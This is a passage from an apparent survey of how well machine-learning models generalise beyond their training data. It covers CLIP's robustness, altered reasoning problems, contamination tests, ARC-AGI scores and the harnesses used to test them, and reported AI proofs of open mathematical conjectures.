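CLIP, a system that OpenAI released in 2021, seemed to break the pattern. It learned to match images with their captions from the web, and it classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes. This lets researchers test it on ImageNet without training it on ImageNet, which they call zero-shot use. Radford and colleagues reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) that CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural shifts by up to 75%.

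Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, argued that a model can't exploit a pattern peculiar to ImageNet if it never trained on ImageNet. An experiment by Miller and colleagues gives this some support. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied directly to CIFAR-10 had a smaller accuracy gap between the original CIFAR-10 test and a rebuilt one than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. But CLIP was only slightly above the usual line relating accuracy on the two tests, so zero-shot use is not the whole explanation.

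Fang and colleagues tested other explanations for CLIP's robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). Networks trained in CLIP's way on captioned ImageNet pictures stayed on the usual line, but switching to pictures from another collection, YFCC, changed their robustness substantially. Fang and colleagues concluded that the choice of training data accounts for most of CLIP's robustness, and that the captions, the training objective and the number of images account for little or none of it.

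This does not show which property of the data matters. Varied photographs might teach a network more general features, or the web might already contain pictures like those in the tests. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-400M, a public collection that other researchers had used to train an open version of CLIP. It contained near copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test made of drawings, while ImageNet's training set contained near copies of only 0.04% of them. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had a near copy in LAION-400M, but only 35% of those with no similar picture there.

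The researchers then removed every training image that was more similar to a test image than any image in ImageNet is, and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy fell only slightly, so near copies of test images could not explain most of its success.

But removing near copies of the test drawings still leaves millions of other drawings in the data. For a second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 random images from the collection by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from sketches, paintings and other renditions. They found that at least 7.9% of the collection, about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. Even in the data from their earlier experiment, at least 6.4% of the images were renditions. CLIP did markedly worse on renditions when they trained it on 57 million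 images that were almost all photographs.

The second study is the stronger evidence on drawings because it removed the whole style, not just the closest matches. It fits the finding by Fang and colleagues that the data are what matter, but makes it less likely that varied photographs alone taught CLIP to recognise drawings. It doesn't explain CLIP's results on photographic tests such as ObjectNet. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also attributes part of CLIP's apparent robustness to overlap with its training data, and reports that CLIP is not robust to artificial shifts.

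Someone who only needs a program to recognise drawings does not need to know whether CLIP generalised to drawings or trained on them. The distinction matters if the program will be used on a kind of image that is rare on the web, because CLIP's score on drawings is weak evidence of how well it will recognise those images.

### Multimodal models on familiar and specialised images

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, later ran the same kind of test on 15 large multimodal models, which answer written questions about images. They used 20 datasets and did not train the models on the tasks. On 11 datasets that mostly show ordinary objects and scenes, Google's Gemini 1.5 averaged 81.6%, while the best earlier result on each dataset averaged 75.7%. On medical and molecular images it averaged 45.6%, compared with 38.3% for random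 guessing and 79.9% for the best specialised systems. On the tumour slides it scored 48.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing and 94.8% for a specialised system.

Zhang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the internal features of several open models, and it did much better than the models' own answers. They concluded that the models could pick up the relevant differences between images but had not learned which medical or molecular terms went with them. Putting labelled examples in the prompt helped considerably, even when the examples came from a different site. It helped less reliably when the examples had a different mix of labels or contained a misleading correlation.

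These models belong to the generation of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, so their scores don't apply to current ones. Testing methods have changed less. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), most benchmarks still consist of everyday photographs and generic questions, and models that do well on them may do much worse on medical images, charts, documents or unusual viewpoints. The benchmarks also rarely vary the wording of the question. *OODBench* (2026) automatically picks out unfamiliar cases from new sources of data, which should make broader tests easier to build. Meanwhile, a hospital considering a new model should test it on its own slides, whatever the model's score on a general benchmark.

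### Common mistakes

A common mistake is to tune on the shifted test. On the tumour slides, the networks that Koh and colleagues trained averaged 70.3% at the new hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 runs will average about 82%, even though the method is no better. The chosen network may be better at that hospital, but its score there is a poor forecast of its score at the next one. Reusing the ImageNet test for years did less harm than feared, and Recht and colleagues suggest that this may be because the available networks were so alike. That reason doesn't apply where networks that are equally accurate on the original data range from 50% to 95% on the shifted data.

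Another mistake is to rely on a single held-out site. Suppose accuracy averages 85% across all hospitals and varies between them with a standard deviation v of 8 points. If an engineer tests n cases at each of m hospitals, the standard error of the estimated average is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{v^2}{m} + \frac{p(1-p)}{mn}}$$

where p is the average accuracy. Testing 10,000 cases at one hospital gives a standard error of 8.0 points. Testing 100 cases at each of ten hospitals gives 2.8 points with a tenth as many cases. An engineer who has data from only a few hospitals can train the network several times, leaving out a different hospital each time, and report every result.

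Engineers also often report accuracy without calibration, which is how closely a network's reported confidence matches how often it is right. In the medical test described earlier, a network that had learned to report a 50% chance of illness for every positive result would become badly miscalibrated if the illness became rarer. Engineers who measured only accuracy would miss this, because the accuracy would not change.

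A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts cases into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of cases in group b and n is the total. Suppose a network reads 1,000 slides from a new hospital. It gives 800 answers with 95% confidence, of which 680 are right, and 200 with 60% confidence, of which 120 are right. Its accuracy is 80% and its calibration error is 8 percentage points, all of it from the confident answers. A pathologist who rechecked only the 200 low-confidence slides would miss 120 of the 200 errors.

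## Testing language models on altered problems

An engineer can test a tumour detector on data from a hospital that she left out of its training data. Outsiders can't run a similar test on most large language models, because the training data are vast and secret. When a model solves a test problem, it may be able to solve problems of that kind, or the training data may have included the problem or a near copy of it, which is called contamination. Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. The model may be unable to solve that kind of problem, or it may solve the same problem on another attempt, because these models usually choose their words partly at random.

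Researchers have two main ways to work around the secrecy of training data. They can train small models on data they know completely, or alter familiar problems so that a memorised answer no longer helps, while trying to keep the difficulty the same.

### Small networks trained on known commands

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built a miniature language called SCAN. Each of its 20,910 commands translates into one sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turn left and then jump, and "jump thrice" means jump three times. They tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then a standard design for translation.

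After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network translated 99.8% of the others correctly. Another network got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. Lake and Baroni also divided the same commands by length, training on those that need up to 22 actions and testing on those that need 24 to 48. The best network got only 20.8% right on this test, and nearly all its successes were on the shortest test commands. When they told the network how long each answer should be, it got 60.2% right, so stopping at the wrong point explained only part of the failure.

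In another split of the data, the training set included "jump" only by itself, while other verbs appeared in many combinations. Anyone who knows "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice", but the networks mostly failed to do this.

The networks may have failed because seeing "jump" alone gives little evidence that it behaves like "walk". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) links the failure to this problem, because the networks' internal representation of the new verb did not resemble those of the verbs they had already learned. The paper therefore tested new combinations of words that were all familiar from other commands, such as "jump around right". The networks did better on some of these tests but still did not learn the rules. Convolutional networks later improved on these results, although *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests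 that they had not fully mastered any rule either. A good SCAN score is also limited evidence of generalisation. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues reversed the task, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions. Networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on this version.

Six years after the original study, Lake and Baroni (2023) largely solved the "jump" problem in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used a standard transformer but changed how they trained it. Each training case contained a few example instructions with their translations and a new instruction to translate. The meanings of the words changed from case to case, so memorising them did not help. The model's error rate was below 1% on SCAN's tests of new words and on similar tests from a second benchmark, COGS.

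The researchers also compared a network with 25 people, who studied 14 examples from an invented language and then translated ten new instructions. People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. The scores are close partly because the researchers chose the network from the most successful of ten training runs and included imitations of typical human mistakes in its training.

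These results refute the claim that ordinary networks can't learn to combine words systematically. Whether the network went beyond its training data depends on what counts as that data, because it had practised working out new words from a few examples many times, though never the particular word it was tested on. Li and Webb's networks similarly learned a rule when the training data were varied enough to make memorising difficult. The benchmark tests that Lake and Baroni's network passed involved new words and word combinations, but not new sentence structures.

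### Longer sums and unfamiliar programs

Length remained a problem for transformers too. In *It Ain't That Bad* (2024), small language models trained on 10,000 three-digit sums got almost every new three-digit sum right but every longer sum wrong. The models in effect ignored the extra digits, so for 1349 + 2705 they would answer 1054, the sum of 349 and 705, instead of 4054. During training, the places to the left of the hundreds had always held zeros, so the data did not show how a nonzero digit there should affect the sum. Xu and colleagues had described the same gap in a simpler setting, where one input never changes during training.

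One remedy is chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tests whether these steps generalise, using models trained from scratch in an artificial environment and then tested with changes to the task, length or format. The reasoning broke down outside the training distribution, and the paper calls it a "brittle mirage". The experiments show that writing out steps does not remove a model's dependence on its training data, but the phrase seems too strong for large language models, because training on much of the web covers far more tasks, lengths and formats than these small models were trained on.

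A problem can also be rare in the training data, or it can be of a kind the data don't cover at all. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) separated these two cases in *Beyond the Training Distribution*. They listed about seven million short arithmetic programs, such as the sine of x plus x, and trained small transformers to write a program from 1,000 of its input-output pairs. An answer counted as correct only if it matched all 1,000 pairs. Because they had the complete list, they could measure how far each test program was from the training programs, in structure and in the shape of its curve.

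To study rarity, the researchers kept the range of programs the same and changed how often each kind occurred. A network trained on an even spread of curve shapes solved 30.5% of new problems drawn the same way, but only about 10% when the mix changed. Another network, trained on programs that varied in both structure and behaviour, solved about 19% of the problems in all three test mixes. The varied training data lowered the network's best score but made it much less sensitive to changes in the mix.

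Voigt and colleagues trained networks on the 80% of programs closest to the centre of the collection and tested them on the rest. Unfamiliar curve shapes did not reduce accuracy, which was 13.1% both inside and outside the training region. But when the structure of the program was unfamiliar, accuracy fell from 18.8% to 13.0%. The networks could apparently combine familiar pieces to produce new behaviour more easily than they could arrange the pieces in new ways. Larger networks did better on both tests, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures widened.

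Outlying structures may also be harder to write, regardless of the training data. Training a second network on some cases from the test region, as Koh and colleagues did for wheat, would show how much of the drop comes from the shift. The networks also had to answer without a chain of thought, so the percentages are weak evidence about current coding systems.

### Altering a problem without making it harder

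The other approach works with any model that researchers can send questions to. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took familiar tasks and changed a rule that normally holds. For example, 35 + 46 is 81 in ordinary arithmetic but 82 in base 9, where the columns count ones and nines. GPT-4 and other models of the time usually did better than chance on the changed tasks but much worse than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues separately checked whether the models understood the new rule, to distinguish misunderstanding the rule from being unable to apply it.

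These changes make the problems harder for people too, who make more mistakes in base 9, so a lower score doesn't prove that a model had memorised its answers to the ordinary sums. It does show that the model's skill at addition depended heavily on the usual form of the problems.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made smaller changes in *GSM-Symbolic*, turning 100 school maths word problems from the popular benchmark GSM8K into templates and generating 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Models generally did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Some of the variation in scores between versions was bound to be chance, because a model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of three percentage points on 100 problems.

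A further test added an irrelevant remark to the problems, which lowered accuracy by up to 65%. For instance, a problem about counting kiwis included the remark that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted five. Chance can't explain drops of that size. But the remark also changes the problem, since a pupil might reasonably assume that a teacher who mentions the small kiwis wants her to take them into account.

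*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) used an even simpler problem, named after Alice in Wonderland. The model is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must work out how many sisters her brother has. If she has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. Most leading models of the time did much better on some versions than on others, although the versions had the same structure and difficulty. Many had an accuracy close to zero, and conventional models often gave confident explanations of wrong answers. Similar control problems ruled out trouble reading the sentences or numbers as the cause. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, did clearly better, but the scores of models such as DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini still varied strongly between versions.

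Running a model many times on each version of a problem helps to identify why it does worse on the altered ones. Suppose a model solves the published version in all 20 runs and each of ten new versions in about 12 of 20. It is unreliable on this kind of problem, and its perfect score on the published version suggests contamination. Now suppose it solves six of the new versions in every run and the other four in none. Its average on the new versions is still 60%, but random error can't explain the pattern. The model's method must depend on some detail that shouldn't matter, which is a failure to generalise.

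### Tests for contamination

If the training data are public, researchers can search them for the test problems, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for CLIP. If the data are secret, the model's probabilities may reveal contamination. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order in which a benchmark's file lists its problems. If that order is arbitrary, it should be no more probable than any other order to a model that never trained on the file. The published order would then have only a one in 100 chance of being the most probable when compared with 99 random orders. This method can miss contamination by reworded problems or a few scattered copies, and it requires access to the model's probabilities.

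Another precaution is to use problems published after the developer collected the training data. This excludes direct copies, but Voigt and colleagues point out that nobody can tell how much such a problem differs from those in the training data. A new programming contest may contain a problem that closely resembles one from ten years ago.

Comparing a model's scores on published and altered problems can also suggest contamination, but only if the two sets are equally difficult. Even then, equal scores don't rule out contamination, because the model may have trained on the published problems but been able to solve them anyway.

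### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has $2^n - 1$ moves. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving the correct procedure in the prompt helped little. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve problems.

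Alex Lawsen soon replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which named Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He objected that the models had to print every move and could run out of space. At about ten tokens per move, a puzzle with 15 disks needs some 330,000 tokens, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was limited to 64,000. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models could write one for 15 disks. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, the rules make it impossible to get everyone across. Apple had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures.

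Lawsen later said that he had written the reply as a joke, but the impossible puzzles were a real mistake. His point about space is only partly right. At ten tokens per move, the limit prevents a full answer from 13 disks upwards, but eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiments and found that models still had trouble at around eight disks, but solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

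Occasional mistakes could explain much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. Suppose a model uses a correct procedure and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete eight disks in 77% of attempts, ten disks in 36%, and twelve disks in 2%. A fall to zero therefore doesn't show that a model has no general method, although occasional mistakes don't explain why the reasoning gets shorter on harder puzzles. The cause matters to an engineer because if a model can write a correct program but can't reliably carry out 1,000 steps itself, she should let it run the program.

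### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured unreliability directly with 544 elementary questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related ones. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam above them.

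The main result compares two measures. Family pass@4 gives credit for success in at least one of four attempts, and family pass^4 gives credit only for success every time. In the simplest case, a model tries each question in a family once and has the same independent chance p of getting each one right. Then

$$\text{at least once} = 1-(1-p)^4, \qquad \text{every time} = p^4$$

If p is 97%, the model will almost certainly solve at least one question in every family, but it will solve all four in only 88.5% of families. A second model might always solve every question in 97 out of 100 families and never solve any in the other three. It would also get 97% of single attempts right, but it would score 97% on both measures. Ordinary accuracy can't distinguish the two models, but a gap between the two measures is a sign of inconsistency.

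The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and scored 100% on family pass@4, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. So even the weaker models could nearly always produce a right answer at some point, but some rarely did so consistently.

The gap may come from random error between runs or from failure on related questions, because the benchmark requires success across both. A model that always solves three questions in a family and always fails the fourth is consistent from run to run, but its skill has not carried over to a close variant. Separating this failure from random error requires repeated runs of each question, which Kelly and colleagues also measure.

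The scores don't measure how often models get everyday questions wrong. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they selected questions on which a failure would look absurd. A question could meet the first condition without being especially difficult for the models. If each model has a 1% chance of error on every attempt, a question has an 18% chance of causing at least one error in the 20 attempts. Because the questions were selected this way, a company can't use the results to predict how often a model will misread its invoices.

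Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and published only about 20% of the final set, which should limit contamination. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, presumably because more reasoning doesn't help if the model has misread the picture.

### Which older failures current models have overcome

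SCAN is no longer an example of something language models can't do. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues gave an OpenAI model a prompt with 14 examples showing how to split a command into smaller ones. The model then got at least 99% of commands right, including in the test of longer sequences. This result doesn't clearly show generalisation, because SCAN had been public for years and the prompt supplied much of the method.

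Current models have also made progress that contamination can't explain. Kelly and colleagues mention a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a programming contest and formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A new result on an open problem can't have been copied from the training data. Such results show what a model can do, but because a proof checker can discard failed attempts, they don't show how often a model will succeed on an ordinary task without a check.

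Simple word problems are a less certain case. The best models' results on Humanity's First Exam suggest that they now handle most elementary text questions, but the exam doesn't include the Alice problem or the kiwi problem. The reasoning models that Nezhurina and colleagues name date from 2024 and early 2025, so their uneven scores don't show that current models have the same weakness. The failures on the exam may not last either, since Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on it over the previous six months. Google is also inviting the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

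## Testing whether systems can learn new kinds of task

Altered arithmetic problems don't show whether a model can learn a new kind of task, because it may have practised on millions like them. To test that, a tester has to give the system a kind of task that neither it nor its developers have seen, and measure how quickly it learns. The AI researcher François Chollet made the case for such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

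Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any amount of skill with training data or built-in knowledge. A Go program and a Go professional may play equally well, but if the program needed millions of games and the professional needed thousands, the professional learned more from each game. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

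$$\text{intelligence} \approx \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training situations do not determine. Suppose two systems each start with priors of 0.2 and reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.5. If one needs experience of 0.3 and the other 4.8, the first scores 1 and the second 0.1.

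Chollet defined these quantities with the program-length measure of complexity that Goldblum and colleagues used. Nobody can compute that measure in general, so the formula can be used to guide the design of tests but not to score a real system. Chollet tried to make his own test fair to both people and machines by assuming only what young children know, such as that objects hold together, that some things pursue goals, and how to count and recognise simple shapes. He also kept the final test puzzles secret.

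### Three generations of puzzles

ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, now runs the test under the name ARC-AGI. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle consists of small coloured grids and has a different rule. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format as two to six pairs of grids that demonstrate the rule, followed by a new grid to which the solver must apply it. For example, the left grid of each pair might show scattered blocks, and the right grid might show the same blocks resting on the bottom edge, as if they had fallen.

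ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format, but its puzzles usually combine several rules or make one depend on another. A grid might contain a key that matches colours to numbers of holes, so the solver has to count the holes in every other shape before colouring it. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), people with no training can solve all the puzzles in this version.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small computer games that come without instructions. At each step the player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a list of permitted actions. The player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. In one public game, the player moves a block through a maze, finds out that a certain tile changes the shape of a key, and has to bring the right key to a door before running out of moves.

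Scores on the games depend on efficiency. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the rule used at the launch, under which each completed level earns

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^{2}\right)$$

with later levels counting for more. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so it is a demanding standard. A player who finishes every level with 26% more actions scores 63%, and one who needs twice as many scores 25%. Only actions that affect the game count, and a system may calculate for as long as it likes between them. The foundation also planned to stop a system after five times the human number of actions. A completed level is then worth at least 4%, so a total below 1% means that a system completed very few levels.

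### The scores so far

ARC Prize holds yearly competitions in which programs run offline, with limited computing power, on private puzzles. It tests commercial models separately on a semi-private set, which is sent to the companies' servers during the test. There are also public puzzles that anyone can practise on, so high scores on them are weaker evidence that a system can learn new kinds of task.

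ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best ARC-AGI-1 score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, reached 97.5% in July 2026. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 came later but was quicker. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% and cost $0.20 per puzzle. That December, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% and a system from the company Poetiq, which has a commercial model revise its answers repeatedly, at 54%. Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026.

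The 2026 competition results came out on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the threshold for a grand prize that nobody had won before. The researcher Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. Her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), adds that the system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

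ARC-AGI-3 scores rose even faster. In March 2026, the foundation's paper on the benchmark reported a best score of 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A revision in April reported a new best of 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, both of which followed over the next few months. The table shows the main results in order. Its harness column describes the software that gave a model memory and tools during the test.

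| 2026 | System | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings, public games | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Schema, public games, self-reported | 99.0% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
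| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Standard | 49.8% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Provider Adapter | 97.5% |
| December | Tufa Labs | Competition entry | 72.56% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal. Chen's team came second in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, 1.40 percentage points behind Tufa Labs. No one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize for that version.

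### Training on the test puzzle and searching for a program

One way to solve a grid puzzle is to keep training during the test. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that starts with random parameters and trains on about 1,000 puzzles, including the demonstrations from the test puzzles but not the answers. Each puzzle has its own parameters, which can come to represent its rule, while the other parameters capture what the puzzles have in common. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. Cognizant's 75-million-parameter network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles using a related method, with altered copies of the training puzzles and an input format that preserves the grid's layout.

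Test-time training makes the distinction between training data and new tasks less clear, because it adjusts the network's parameters to a few demonstrations of the new rule before the network answers. The network then only has to generalise from those demonstrations to one more grid. As with the sine curve, a few examples from the new region help more than any number from the old one.

A second approach searches for a short program that turns each demonstration's input into its output. The search can discard any program that gets a demonstration wrong. If several programs pass, it usually chooses the shortest. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built such a system without a neural network. It keeps a population of programs, varies them, and retains those that compress the puzzle best. It solved 13.33% of the public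 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 competition with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, which suggests that the two methods solve partly different puzzles.

In the games, the successful systems also work out explicit rules. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic model, writing the mechanics as logical rules and using its own shorthand to track the state of play. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 had earlier translated games into algebra and written its own equations for reflections.

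Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, made this the explicit method of their harness, Schema. A language model first decides which patches of colour are objects, then writes the game's rules as a program. The harness checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened in the game so far, and the model revises the rules when a prediction is wrong. The model can then test plans inside the program, which suits the scoring rule because a plan that fails there uses no actions in the game. The 99% is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran every game that scored below 80 with a second model and kept the higher result.

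### Why the harness changes the score

Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% without any change to its parameters. A game can take hundreds of actions, and the model receives a new request for each one. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses older material when the record gets too long.

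Small losses of information add up over a long game. A model with a 1% chance at each step of failing to pass on something essential, such as what a certain tile did two levels ago, has only a 13% chance of getting through 200 steps without such a loss. ARC Prize's results at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, but with the Provider Adapter it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at medium effort and above. If working out the rules had been the main difficulty, more effort should have helped under both. Under the Standard harness, maximum effort also cost less than medium effort, about $26,000 against $48,000, because the model needed fewer actions.

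OpenAI had argued in July that the official harness hid what its models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. With these two settings, its score on the public games rose to 38.3%, from the 13.3% that Zeng and colleagues cite. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the model's official score of 7.8%, which comes from different games.

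The opposite reading is that part of the score comes from the harness. ARC Prize wants to measure the model's own ability, and engineers who build a harness for a particular test may put their own understanding of the test into it. With a hand-made harness, in tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, where the strategies the engineers had supplied were useless.

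These arguments concern different kinds of harness, which Chollet distinguished in his reply to OpenAI. He ruled out software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer if the developer reports the settings and the cost. The Provider Adapter belongs to the second group, so Astra's 99.9% is hard to attribute to somebody else's understanding of the games. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, while the Standard harness replaces most of the model's equivalent memory with a notebook.

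The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models because it gives them all the same help. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored more than ten points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on this harness, although Astra had a perfect score with its own adapter. An engineer choosing a system for a job should test it with the memory and tools it will have in use, since a ranking from another harness may not hold under those conditions.

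### New mathematics

Proofs of open conjectures are a second kind of evidence, since a model can't have copied them from its training data. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture posed by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1979.

The conjecture that VP ≠ VNP concerns formulas that are easy to write down but may be impossible to calculate efficiently. For a square table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products. A standard shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but it relies on the minus signs, and the known general methods for the permanent need roughly twice as many steps with each extra row. If the conjecture is true, any method that calculates the permanent using only arithmetic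 operations needs a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

Both companies also published their proofs in Lean 4, a formal language in which software can check every logical step. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed an external check by three independently written verification programs. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* says that an internal research version of Claude produced that proof and wrote the accompanying paper, and that the two companies' approaches partly differed. Anthropic acknowledged at publication that no human mathematician had yet checked its work, and neither report describes a complete independent review of either proof.

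A machine check settles whether the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms in the file, but somebody who knows the field still has to read the definitions to judge whether they express Valiant's conjecture. Reading them is much less work than checking the whole proof, because they are far shorter. A proof that has passed three separate checkers is therefore much stronger evidence than an unchecked manuscript, even before mathematicians understand it.

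On 24 November, OpenAI published nine more papers. One claims that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as $n^{2.25}$ and that no method can do better in the same model of arithmetic, which would answer a question open since 1969. Another claims a method faster than the fast Fourier transform, which is used throughout signal processing. Root.cz notes that OpenAI has formalised the main claims of both papers in Lean, but that the methods' practical value will depend on how well they run on real hardware.

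There is also a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof's Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Because a person took part, the proof is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone. RBC-Ukraine cautions that this and the other recent proofs are not confirmed until independent experts have examined them.

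Specialists have taken the VP ≠ VNP proofs seriously. Tom Gur of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented. Varun Kanade of Oxford thought the results might bring researchers closer to solving P versus NP, the best-known problem in the field, though probably only with new ideas. These are first reactions and do not verify the proofs.

### New skills or practised ones

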